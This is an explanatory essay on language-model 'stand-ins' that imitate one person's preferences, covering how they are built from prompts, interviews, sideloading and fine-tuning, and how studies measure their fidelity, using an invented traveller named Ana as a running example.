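# Simulated users as a way to learn a person's preferences, and the limits of their fidelity

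## What a simulated user is and what it is asked to do

A simulated user is a computer model that answers questions or takes actions in place of a human user. Engineers have long used such models to test search engines and telephone dialogue systems. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, have made it practical to simulate one particular person, so that others can question the model when the person is not there. Much of the interest in these personal simulations comes from software that acts on people's behalf. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such programs delegation assistants and lists travel planning as one of their jobs.

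A delegation assistant has to predict choices that its user has never faced. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may pick a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have wanted to avoid but never mentioned. Checking with the user before every purchase would prevent the mistake, but the user would then have to do much of the work. Current models are also unreliable at judging when to check. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios, and every model stopped to ask less often when it had to carry out a task with tools than when it only had to judge a proposed action.

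Past records help less than their volume suggests. Someone who flies the same route every month leaves dozens of bookings that all give the same information about their preferences. Branwen (2026) makes the same point about written archives in *Guardian Angels*, a proposal for highly personal language models, arguing that a person's answers to a dozen well-chosen questions could improve a model of their beliefs in ways that millions more words of their ordinary writing might not. Branwen bases this on experience with a large personal archive and gives no measurement.

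### Ana and her stand-in

Ana is an invented traveller whose assistant books her flights. The assistant must learn whether she will accept a cheaper trip with a connection instead of a more expensive direct one. If asked about a very large number of trips, she would say yes to 30% of them. Nobody can ask her that often, so the assistant's developer builds a stand-in, a model meant to answer or act as one particular person would. (Other writers call this a digital twin, clone or user simulator.) Ana's stand-in says yes to 60% of the same trips.

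The stand-in draws on a profile, which is the assistant's software's stored estimate of Ana's preferences. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) lists several forms of profile that researchers have tried, including a statement of the user's goals, demographic or biographical facts, an interview transcript and a string of learned numbers. A profile can also be a probability, such as a 60% chance that Ana accepts a connection.

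A real answer is a reply from Ana herself, and a simulated answer is a reply from the stand-in. A probe is a question or situation chosen because her response would reveal a lot about her preferences. Asking whether she would spend five hours in Frankfurt to save €150 is a better probe than asking whether she would like to pay less for the same seat, since nearly everyone would say yes to the second question. Unexpressed behaviour is what she would do or say in a situation that her records don't cover. If all her past bookings are short direct flights, every choice about a connection is unexpressed behaviour, and her assistant has to get those choices right.

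The gap between 30% and 60% does harm because one figure is below half and the other is above it. An assistant that follows the stand-in's more common answer will book the connection every time, though Ana would have refused it on 70% of her trips. Always booking direct, which requires no stand-in, would have suited her on that same 70%. Lowering the stand-in's rate to 30% would not be enough, since it could still accept connections on the wrong trips. If its answers were unrelated to hers, the two would agree on 58% of trips (0.3 × 0.3 plus 0.7 × 0.7), which is still worse than always booking direct.

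In *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper on AI copies of people, Brunet (2026) proposes a stricter aim, that a copy should match the distribution of responses the person might give under given conditions. Ana's chance of accepting an overnight connection before a meeting differs from her chance of accepting a short one at the start of a holiday, and the stand-in should get both right.

### What Ana does, what she says and what she wants

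Ana's behaviour is what she does, including which flights she books. Her stated preference is what she says she wants. Her actual preference, in this case, is the trade-off between time and money that she would stand by after thinking about it. The three can differ. If her employer refunds only the lowest fare, she will book many connecting flights while telling everyone that she hates them, and neither her bookings nor her complaints establish what she would do with her own money on a free weekend.

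Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Ellis and Huang compared this method with written instructions. In their online experiment, 267 American adults chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Afterwards they made 13 new, similar choices. An agent working from a participant's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and one working from the written instructions predicted 71%. That difference is less than half a choice out of 13, so the averages give little reason not to ask people what they want.

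In the same experiment, two past choices worked as well as the instructions participants wrote. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they worked about as well as the full set of choices, so written instructions can convey a person's preferences, but people have trouble writing them. The trouble was greatest among people whose choices violated the standard theory of rational choice, for instance by preferring a sure prize to a larger risky one and then reversing when the odds of both shrank by the same factor. Ellis and Huang suspect that preferences are even harder to state when a decision has many dimensions, as choosing a flight does, but their experiment used lotteries with a few summary figures printed beside each, so it did not test this.

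They scored both agents on how well they predicted further choices, which are behaviour. There is no similar record of Ana's preference to check against, and inferring it from her behaviour requires an assumption. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that several common methods of training AI systems on human judgements assume that a reward or utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them, describes human preferences well. If Ana's choices shift with her mood or with the way a website displays the fare, a stand-in might copy them accurately, but there might be no fixed score behind them to recover.

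### One person, a population, or any user at all

The word "twin" can be misleading because researchers use it for models of both individuals and crowds. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes replicas of whole populations. Each simulated person gets a set of demographic attributes, and a further layer adjusts the combined output to match observed totals, such as how much people moved around during pandemic lockdowns. *AI YOU Town* (2026) distinguishes between demographic personas like these, imitations of fictional or public figures, and simulations of real individuals, which have to follow one person's behaviour and changing preferences over time.

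A population model can get its totals right without any simulated member of it resembling a real person. Suppose travellers as a whole accept 30% of connections. The total is the same whether every traveller accepts three connections in ten, or three travellers in ten accept every connection and the others accept none. It is therefore not enough for Ana's assistant to work out which kind of traveller she is. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, and also separates personalised agents, which are tools adjusted to suit a user, from personal agents, which replicate the user. Ana's assistant is a personalised agent and her stand-in is a personal one. The stand-in has to do more than pass for human because, as Brunet points out, a chatbot can be strongly human-like without resembling anyone in particular.

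A simulated user for testing software has less to live up to. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, a book-length treatment, give a definition wide enough for any of these models. A simulator is a rule that takes the task *T*, the information about the user *U*, the system in use *S* and the history of the interaction so far *H*, and returns the next action *A*:

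π : (*T*, *U*, *S*, *H*) → *A*

The models differ mostly in *U*. In a test of a booking site, *U* might be "an impatient traveller with little technical skill". In a population model it is one draw from a demographic table, and in a stand-in it is Ana's profile.

How accurate a simulated user must be also depends on its use. Balog and Zhai require simulated behaviour to match the observed behaviour of real users in similar contexts. They add that an imperfect simulator can still be useful, because an engineer often wants to know only which of two systems works better, and an error that affects both equally will largely cancel. An error by Ana's stand-in doesn't cancel, because the assistant uses the answer itself. If the stand-in answers 60% instead of 30%, the assistant buys her the wrong ticket.

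Success in software testing is therefore weak evidence that simulating a particular person will work. The testing literature also has gaps. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reports that direct comparisons between simulated and human users in interactive settings are still scarce, and *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) observes that earlier work on training models specifically to simulate users aimed at generic users rather than specific individuals.

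### The cycle, and where errors enter

Learning about a person through a stand-in takes five steps, which then repeat. Errors can enter at every one of them.

1. Collect data about the person. For Ana this might mean bookings, emails about travel and a short interview. The data are partial and often ambiguous: a booking she made under her employer's fare rule looks just like one she made freely.

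2. Build the stand-in, for example by giving a language model a description of Ana or by training it further on her messages. The underlying model brings tendencies of its own. DAPLab's *Digital Twins* (2025), from a research group at Columbia University, reports that richer descriptions of the people being imitated pushed simulated results in a more politically progressive direction. A model that fills the gaps in Ana's profile with what thrifty travellers usually say could reach 60% in a similar way.

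3. Probe the stand-in, alone or together with others. It can respond to thousands of fares in an afternoon, or plan a joint holiday with a stand-in for Ana's sister. The wording of a probe may shift the simulated answer, and in a joint conversation one stand-in's mistake becomes part of what the other responds to.

4. Put the results to the person. The assistant shows Ana a few predicted choices and asks whether they are right. She may agree because a prediction sounds reasonable, or because agreeing is quick. People are also uncertain judges of such predictions. When Ellis and Huang let participants choose which of the two agents would act for them, the share who picked the better one was not significantly above a coin toss.

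5. Update the profile. Real answers can correct it. The danger lies in storing simulated answers under the same label as real ones, because the stand-in's 60% then goes into the next profile with what looks like more evidence behind it.

Simulated answers spell out what Ana's profile and the language model already imply, so even a thousand of them add no new observations of her. New information about her comes only when someone collects data from her or asks her about the results. Simulation can still be useful because it may reveal a case where those implications are odd or uncertain and worth asking her about.

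Branwen's proposal combines most of this cycle in one design. The system would train several copies of a language model on a person's emails, chat logs and other writing, use them to generate informative questions, ask the person those questions, and train again on the replies. It would also score the copies on how well they had predicted each reply, and occasionally replace the worst with a new copy. In mid-2026 Branwen was still exploring a first prototype, so the design has no results yet.

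### Origins

*Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) traces user simulation to work on information retrieval in the 1970s and on dialogue systems in 1997. According to *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques* (2006), by Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, a spoken booking system had to learn when to ask, confirm or move on, but there were too few recorded conversations to cover the possibilities. Dialogue researchers therefore trained a simulated caller on the recordings and let the system practise on it, so that it could try strategies that no recording contained. Schatzmann and colleagues wrote that the aim was not to model the precise characteristics of an individual user. Recommender researchers adopted the same tools. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*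 (2025) describes simulators that work through an agenda of goals, later ones that learn behaviour from data with neural networks, and current ones that run on language models.

Research on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, led to a related idea. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify a goal for a powerful machine without listing human values, though he said at the outset that he did not think this was an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would consider good upon reflection, and Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good a person would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. Using either in practice would require a way to predict a person's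 considered judgement. Under such a design, Ana's assistant would book the flight she would endorse after thinking it over, and her replies at the moment of booking might be poor evidence of which flight that is.

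## Building a stand-in for one person

A developer can give a stand-in information about a person in two ways. One is to put it in the prompt, the text a language model reads before it answers. The other is to train the model further, which changes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it writes. Ana could read a prompt and delete a line, which she cannot do with weights, but training can absorb more of her writing than a prompt has room for.

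### Describing the person in a prompt

The simplest prompt lists a few demographic facts, such as that Ana is 38, works as an accountant and lives in Madrid. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from Semilattice, a company that simulates customer audiences, reviews how well this works. In early studies, models given real people's demographic details reproduced the spread of opinion in many social groups, but the researchers did not check individual answers. Later work found that such prompts often produce what outsiders think of a group instead of what its members say about themselves, and that they make the members too alike. Ana's stand-in would have the tastes of a typical accountant. However, the prompt takes her only a minute to write and reveals little about her.

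If she writes the persona herself, she can add what she thinks matters, such as a dislike of airports. This takes a few minutes and lets her decide what to reveal, but she may leave out preferences she has never had to put into words. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that persona descriptions can be too thin to predict preferences on a specific task, and that people struggle to turn their own standards into written instructions. Ellis and Huang's participants had the same difficulty when writing instructions for choosing lotteries.

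Researchers can get around some of this by asking the questions themselves. One data set, Twin-2K-500, contains answers from over 2,000 people to more than 500 survey questions. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave 1,052 people a two-hour interview as well as surveys. A developer then pastes a person's answers or transcript into the prompt. The extra detail helps, but these stand-ins still tend to answer more like the average person when a question is unlike the ones in their material. Collecting the material also takes hours of the person's time, and an interview may include details about Ana's health, money or family that a flight assistant doesn't need.

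### Sideloading

In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) take the written description much further. Sideloading, an idea from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, means building a model of a living person and improving it through that person's corrections. Turchin is mainly interested in preserving people after death. He tried the method on himself and several friends who agreed to it.

He begins by ranking facts by how well they predict future behaviour. Age, birthplace and native language rank near the top, the name of an old literature teacher ranks far lower, and phone numbers he has forgotten have no predictive value. The strongest facts, at least 100 and preferably 500, go at the start of the prompt so that the model considers all of them in every answer. Less predictive memories go into a separate file that the software searches when they are relevant to a question, because a trivial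 memory in the prompt will turn up in answers far too often. For Ana, "gets airsick in small planes" belongs in the prompt, and the name of a hotel she once stayed at goes in the searchable file.

The loader comes before the facts and is a general set of instructions that stays the same from person to person. Its roughly 30 rules cover where to look for facts, how to reason before answering, and how to write out the person's thoughts, actions and surroundings alongside their speech. The loader also sets a scene, and Turchin recommends an ordinary day because extreme events produced behaviour that had little to do with the personality. Chat messages the person has sent serve as samples of their style.

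The living person then questions the stand-in and corrects it. If it gets a fact wrong, they add the right one. If its manner is wrong, they add more samples of their writing or a rule such as "be less rude". If its replies are in the wrong format, they edit the loader. They may also restart the model or try another one, since Turchin found that identical prompts could give very different results.

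After about a month of work, Turchin estimated that his sideload got 70% of the facts of his life right and his manner 20% right. He rated its ability to produce original insights at nearly zero. These are his own estimates, and he acknowledges that he had already written down answers to the questions he expected. None of them measures whether the sideload could predict a choice he had not yet made, which is the ability Ana's assistant would need.

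Many of the problems came from the underlying model. Turchin's sideload was cruder and more aggressive than he is. He attributes this to the model's stereotypes about his age and nationality overriding the facts he had supplied. The sideload also dropped his personality when asked complex questions and answered like an AI assistant. The correction loop is tiring because the person has to judge answer after answer, and they may start to pick up the model's habits.

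The method can also be expensive and put private information at risk. A prompt of a million tokens (words or pieces of words) cost about $1 per answer in 2024, and a day of experiments could cost $100. Turchin's files contained 15 years of diaries and descriptions of close friends and relatives, so a leak would expose other people too. He chose to publish his personality data, but anyone who wants to keep such a file private still has to send it to the company that runs the model.

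### Showing the model past judgements

People can also reveal their preferences by choosing between options. He and colleagues asked 32 professional annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies and pick the more helpful one or, in a separate task, the more harmless one. Annotators could also say they had no preference. The researchers then put one to eight of an annotator's judgements into a prompt as examples and had a language model predict that annotator's judgements on other pairs.

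The model first predicts whether the annotator would have a preference at all, using roughly equal numbers of examples labelled "preference" and "no preference". If it predicts no preference, the procedure stops. Otherwise, the model uses a second prompt, with examples only of pairs where the annotator took a side, to predict which reply the annotator would favour. For Ana, the first step would be to predict whether she cares which of two flights she takes, and the second would be to predict which one she wants.

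Splitting the task into two steps limits each step to two options and treats indifference as a separate answer. But any mistake in the first step makes the final answer wrong.

He and his colleagues also tested two additions to the examples: a log of the annotator's clicks, scrolling and mouse movements during the task, and a spoken explanation the annotator recorded afterwards while watching a replay of the session. The table gives the average share of judgements that the models predicted correctly. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%.

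| What the prompt contained | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the annotator | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgements | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgements and interaction logs | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgements and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |

The researchers recommend giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight examples with explanations, which reached 58.1% accuracy on harmlessness and 55.8% on helpfulness. Some of the gain is specific to the annotator, since accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness when the examples came from a different annotator. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, predicting the majority view would always be wrong, but the models still matched the annotator a little over a third of the time.

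However, a much simpler method, always guessing each annotator's most frequent answer, was not significantly worse than PersonaJudge on either task. For Ana, the equivalent is to always book direct. A stand-in that can't beat this method has learned little about when a person would depart from their usual answer, though the four models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may get more out of the same examples.

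The hardest annotators to predict were those who often had no preference and those who often disagreed with everyone else. The second group is a particular problem for personal stand-ins, because an assistant that follows the majority serves people with unusual tastes worst.

Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgement and about five minutes more to explain it. At that rate, the 40 explained judgements from which the researchers drew their examples would take nearly four hours. The interaction logs took no extra time to collect, but they record a person's mouse movements and key presses in fine detail, and they made the predictions worse.

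### Why a chat model imitates people badly

Most of these methods rely on chat models. A chat model starts as a base model, which learns to predict text of all kinds, and its developer then trains it to be a helpful assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this second stage makes the model a poor imitation of a user, because it learns to give complete, tidy and cooperative answers, while real users are brief and vague and leave when they have what they want.

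They tested this by telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to play a user. In one test, GPT-4o asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it was unsure and asked for the answer. GPT-4o supplied it about 61% of the time, which someone who really wanted to know would not do. Its opening messages were also less varied in wording than those of real users, scoring 74% on a measure of variety compared with 94%. It almost never ended a conversation where the real user had.

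A stronger chat model does not necessarily do better. GPT-4o beat the smaller GPT-4o mini on three of the study's six measures but did worse on the other three, including staying in the user's role. These are 2024 models, but Branwen describes a similar problem with the much newer GPT-5.5 Pro in *Guardian Angels*. It imitates Branwen's writing worse than GPT-3 did in 2020, Branwen writes, despite being far more capable and having access to millions more words of it. This is one writer's untested impression. The narrow variety probably arises because, as Dahiya writes, training on human ratings sharply reduces the diversity of a model's output. A stand-in for Ana built on such a model starts with an agreeable, average manner that her profile has to override.

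### What training on a person's words rewards

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen text. The usual aim is to lower the next-token loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token from the ones before it:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁, …, *wᵢ*₋₁, *s*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the response, *wᵢ* is the *i*th token the person wrote, *s* is the situation the person was responding to, and *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If Ana wrote "I'd rather fly direct" and the model gave "direct" a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.1, it would add 2.30.

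The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often outcomes occur. Suppose Ana accepts 30% of a set of connections that the model cannot tell apart. Predicting yes with a probability of 30% gives an average loss of 0.61 on her answers, and predicting 60% gives 0.79. Training on enough of her real answers would therefore move her stand-in's prediction from 60% towards 30%.

The formula has drawbacks for learning preferences. It weights every token equally, so in a 200-word email where Ana turns down a connection, the greeting and small talk contribute far more to the loss than the refusal does. It also rewards predicting what she wrote or did regardless of her reasons, so a booking forced by her employer's fare rule counts as much as one she made freely.

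### Models trained to play the user

Post-training can teach a model to act as a user as well as an assistant. Naous and colleagues took about 344,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT and trained base models to write the human's side. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a one-line summary of what the user wanted. The models learned to produce each user message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to output a special marker when the user had stopped. The summaries were deliberately vague, because the models merely repeated a summary that included every detail, and could not be steered towards a task without one.

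UserLM-8b, the larger of the two resulting models, stayed in the user's role in 94% of trials on the test where GPT-4o had often supplied the answer. Its opening messages were as varied as real people's. On a separate set of conversations, it had a perplexity of about 7, meaning that it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens. A chat model of the same size had a perplexity of 36. Giving that chat model the same training lowered its perplexity only to about 27, which supports the researchers' view that a base model is a better starting point.

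They also had simulated users bring maths and coding tasks to a GPT-4o assistant. The assistant succeeded 74.6% of the time when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic, but UserLM-8b often added demands not in the original task, which would lower the score whether or not real users add them too.

UserLM-8b learned what users have in common, but it has no information about Ana in particular. Naous and colleagues suggest using the model as a starting point for more personal models, which might then need less data about each group or person. Training the general model would take none of Ana's time, because the data comes from other people's conversations.

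#### Learning from clicks

*Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents UserMirrorer, a method for turning the logs of recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and streaming services, into training data. Each example contains a user's profile and history, a list of items, and the one the user chose.

Clicks are hard to learn from because the log doesn't record why the user clicked, and some clicks are accidents. The researchers therefore had two language models, one stronger than the other, write ten possible decision processes for each choice. Each process covered what prompted the user to look, which features of the items mattered, and how the user weighed them. The researchers kept the cases where the weaker model's processes left much more uncertainty about the choice than the stronger model's did, because a small model could learn the most from them. They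 discarded any case where none of the stronger model's processes led to the item the user had picked.

They first fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, on explanations that led to the right item. They then trained it on pairs of explanations with direct preference optimisation, which raised the probability of the explanation that led to the right item relative to the one that did not. The model's accuracy at picking the user's choice out of five items rose from 22.7% to 46.0% after the first stage and 55.0% after the second. Chance is 20%, and a model about ten times larger scored 39.7% without this training.

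Those figures come from seven data sets in which the researchers had to make up most of each list, because the logs did not record what else the user had seen. In the one data set with real lists, which contained news articles, accuracy rose from 19.9% to 34.0%. This result is the better guide to how the method would do on a live website.

The filter that removes accidental clicks may also remove genuine but unusual ones. If Ana once picked a night train over a cheap flight and the stronger model produced no explanation that led to the train, the training data would lose a choice that set her apart from other travellers. The models made up the explanations, and nobody asked the users whether they were true. Building the data takes none of the users' time, but it requires a company to keep their profiles and histories.

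#### One model for each group of similar writers

Dahiya's system, Anacreon, comes closer to individual people. The developer first trains a program to recognise authorship by placing samples by the same writer close together on a kind of map and samples by different writers far apart. The developer then picks people who have written a lot as reference points and assigns each piece of text in a large public collection to the nearest one. Each cluster gets an adapter, a relatively small set of extra weights added to a shared base model. Dahiya calls the set of 400 adapters a mixture of minds.

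Training uses the next-token loss, and before each response the model also has to predict a chain of emotions, a short account of the feelings the situation might cause. Another language model writes these accounts and extracts survey questions and answers from people's posts. About 90% of the agree-or-disagree questions it extracted had positive answers, so Dahiya included every non-neutral question twice, once worded positively and once negatively, to keep the trained model from simply learning to agree.

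Dahiya tested Anacreon on small and medium-sized merchants who take card payments in person. The median cluster scored 0.775 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as wrong as possible. On a five-point question, that is an average error of 0.9 points. Dahiya reports that this beats earlier systems, but the comparison uses different data sets and slightly different measures. As Dahiya describes the method, the test questions and answers came from the merchants' later text, so the score does not show how well the system would predict their replies to a real survey.

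Each adapter represents people who write alike but can want different things. Training went badly for clusters that contained contradictory statements, and the weakest clusters did only slightly better than random guessing. Dahiya says the grouping protects privacy because no adapter is a profile of one person. However, the system infers demographic and psychological traits from public posts, and can do so without help from the people who wrote them.

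#### One person's own writing

A model can be fine-tuned on a single person's writing if there is enough of it. Turchin and Sitelew cite a version of GPT-3 that Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues fine-tuned on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Ordinary readers could not tell its answers from Dennett's, but experts could do so more often than chance. Sounding like Dennett to a casual reader is easier than making the choices he would make.

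Turchin and Sitelew still prefer a long prompt, because developers usually cannot fine-tune the best models until a year or two after release, changes are expensive, and nobody can see what a fine-tuned model has absorbed. Branwen disagrees. He argues that a prompt mostly helps a model find answers it can already give, so a prompted model will never accurately imitate someone very unlike the people in its training data. Neither side has compared the two methods on the same person.

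Branwen also concedes that fine-tuned models often memorise a sentence without being able to use it. If Ana once wrote "never again via Frankfurt", the model might complete that phrase perfectly and still book her through Frankfurt when a request is worded differently. Preparing the text also takes the person considerable effort, and private emails end up in the model's weights, where they are hard to remove.

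### Updating the stand-in as new data arrive

People change, but each stand-in described so far stays the same until someone rebuilds or edits it. Ana, for example, may start to mind overnight flights after she has a child. *Guardian Angels* proposes training the model continually through dynamic evaluation, a technique from an earlier generation of language models. The model predicts each new piece of text, then the software computes the loss and adjusts the weights before the next piece arrives. If Ana corrects a booking on Monday, her stand-in's weights will already reflect the correction on Tuesday.

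A model that trains only on new text can lose what it learned before. Branwen would mix in a little old data, which would add perhaps 5% more computation, and considers the problem largely solved for large models. The training itself adds more. Branwen estimates that dynamic evaluation takes over three times as much computation as running a fixed model, and the proposal calls for several models per person, whose disagreements would show where the system is unsure.

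The design also has the model annotate the person's archive, partly because it can memorise a sentence without being able to use it. The model would write a profile of the person, summarise each file, and explain what particular statements mean, then train again on the annotated archive. Next to "never again via Frankfurt", it might note that Ana had missed a connection there and now avoids short layovers. Training on the same point in several forms makes the model more likely to apply it to a new question. But if the note is wrong, and Ana was only complaining about the food, training will reinforce the mistake along with the original sentence.

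Branwen is founding a company, Guardian Angel Intelligence, to develop the still untested design. The planned prototype is a model of under 100 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about a gigabyte of Branwen's own text, including more than a million chat messages. Success with that much text would be little evidence that the design would work for Ana, whose archive is a few hundred emails and some bookings. Branwen expects that a working version could later be adapted to need much less text.

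The user would spend the most time on the system in the early weeks, answering many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. Branwen suggests designing for a cost of more than $1,000 a month and selling first to executives and researchers. The system would hold its owner's emails, private chats and work, and Branwen considers ordinary cloud services inadequate for that, partly because American law gives weak protection to data that people give to a company. Branwen instead proposes dedicated, tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections. These would help keep outsiders away from Ana's data but would not make it easier for her to have the model forget something it had already learned.

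## How closely stand-ins match the people they imitate

Fidelity is how closely a stand-in's responses match those of the person it imitates, on questions whose answers it was not given. Repeating an answer that is already in the prompt doesn't show that a stand-in can predict new ones. Researchers therefore ask a person many questions, hide some of the answers from the stand-in, and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. Most of this work uses surveys because their answers are easy to score. Conversations need other tests because they have no single right reply.

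### The measures

Held-out accuracy is the share of hidden answers that the stand-in predicts exactly. It works well for questions with a few separate options. On a rating scale, it counts small and large errors the same, so researchers often score the distance instead. If Ana rates a trip 5 out of 7 and her stand-in predicts 6, it is off by one step out of a possible six, for an accuracy of 83%. Distance scores tend to be high because even a random guess is usually fairly close.

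Both scores need a point of comparison, because many survey questions have one popular answer, and a program with no information about Ana can do well by always giving it. The accuracy of this strategy is called the modal-answer baseline. No program that gives everyone the same answer can beat it on exact matches, so a stand-in that beats it must be telling people apart.

Retest consistency is how often people repeat their own answer when asked again, usually a few weeks later. People misread questions, change their minds, and pick almost at random when they don't care. Dividing the stand-in's accuracy by this figure makes allowance for that:

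normalised accuracy = stand-in's accuracy ÷ retest consistency

A stand-in scores 100% if it predicts a person's answers as well as the person's own second set of answers does. Higher scores are possible. Suppose Ana would accept a particular connection on 30% of days, depending on her mood. Her answers on two different days would agree 58% of the time, but a stand-in that always said no would be right 70% of the time, so its normalised accuracy would be 70/58, or 121%.

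Normalised accuracy also gives the stand-in credit for everything the popular answer would have got right. A stricter ratio leaves that out:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy − modal baseline) ÷ (retest consistency − modal baseline)

Correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher answers. Researchers can calculate it across one person's answers to many questions or across many people's answers to one question, and the two results can differ greatly. Suppose Ana and her sister each rate ten trips and, like nearly everyone, prefer short flights to 14-hour layovers. A stand-in based only on what travellers in general like will get a high correlation across Ana's ten ratings. But it will predict the same rating from both sisters for each trip, so its predictions won't correlate with the answers across people.

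Researchers can also compare a stand-in with a generic simulation, in which the same model answers the same questions with no information about the person. If Ana's stand-in agrees with the generic simulation more often than with Ana, its answers come mostly from the model's defaults.

### Interviews with 1,052 Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, revised in 2026 with a newer model) is the best-known test of personal stand-ins. In mid-2024, an AI interviewer held two-hour interviews with 1,052 US adults. Its script came from the American Voices Project, an existing study of American life, and covered people's life stories, families, work, health, money and politics. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality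 test. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

In the revised version, Claude Opus 5.5 answered as each person using one of five inputs: demographic facts, a short self-description, survey answers, the interview transcript, or both the survey answers and the transcript. When the model predicted a survey answer, the researchers removed that question from the input. They also dropped 27 survey questions that closely matched something in the interview script, which left 150.

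The table gives the share of answers that each method predicted exactly. The last two columns apply the formulas above to these averages.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
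| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Survey answers and interview | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Stand-ins built from demographics alone reach a normalised accuracy of 76%, compared with 75% for the popular answer. Demographics add only 1.1 of the 20.2 points between that baseline and the retest. The survey and interview together add 13.5 points, which is good evidence that the stand-ins picked up something about individuals, because no set of answers shared by everyone could have produced that gain. Self-descriptions, the kind of persona Ana might write for herself, added almost nothing.

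The fine-tuned model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored only 62.2% when trained on demographics instead of interviews and surveys, so most of its advantage came from the richer material. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, scored 72.6% using demographics and the other survey answers. This is about as good as Opus with the survey and interview, but the trees also needed other people's answers to the question they were predicting. Opus did not need those answers, which matters when a stand-in has to answer questions nobody has asked before.

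The claim that AI can copy people with 85% accuracy comes from the 2024 version of the study, where 85% was the normalised accuracy of interview-based stand-ins running on GPT-4o. In the revised paper, GPT-4o's normalised accuracy from interviews is 83% and its raw accuracy is 65.6%, so it was wrong about a third of the time. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and a fourth holds equity in it. The researchers collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company existed.

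#### How much of the interview the stand-ins needed

In an exploratory test, Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each transcript. Accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the interview's advantage over the popular answer. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries gave 68.7%, so little of the useful information was in how people expressed themselves.

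A 24-minute interview might not do as well as a random fifth of a long one, because the random fifth still touches on many topics, some of which a short interview would have to skip.

The researchers also had Opus check whether the transcripts of 200 participants already contained their survey answers. Opus found 10.5% of the answers stated outright and 41.4% either stated or implied. For example, one person mentioned having been on disability for about 17 years, which implies that they have no supervisor at work. The transcripts covered 70% of questions about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about political attitudes and votes. On questions whose answers were neither stated nor clearly implied, the interview-based stand-ins still beat the demographic ones by 5 points. The overall score therefore mixes looking up facts with predicting opinions, and predicting opinions is closer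 to what Ana's assistant has to do.

#### Personality and choices about money

The personality test measures the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five predicted scores with their five real ones. Stand-ins built from demographics had a correlation of 0.73, those built from the survey and interview together had 0.86, and the participants' own retest had 0.95. All three are high partly because the correlation is calculated across traits within one person, so predicting a typical personality is enough to raise a stand-in's score.

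The average error is easier to interpret. On a five-point scale, it was 0.65 both for the demographic stand-ins and for predicting the sample's average scores for everyone. Using the survey and interview together reduced it to 0.47, about halfway to the retest error of 0.30.

Richer material did not make the stand-ins more accurate in the economic games. In one of them, the dictator game, a participant receives $5 and decides how much to share with a stranger. The others measure trust, repayment of trust, contributions to a common pot, and cooperation when betrayal pays better. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stand-ins' average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with the survey and interview, a difference that was not statistically significant. Predicting the average choice in each game gave an error of 0.28, while participants' own choices on a retest differed from their original ones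 by an average of 0.21. Participants were consistent enough for a good stand-in to do better, but none of the prompted stand-ins did.

Fine-tuning lowered the error to 0.24, but the model did this by giving nearly everyone the same answer. A stand-in can therefore improve its score without learning anything about the person.

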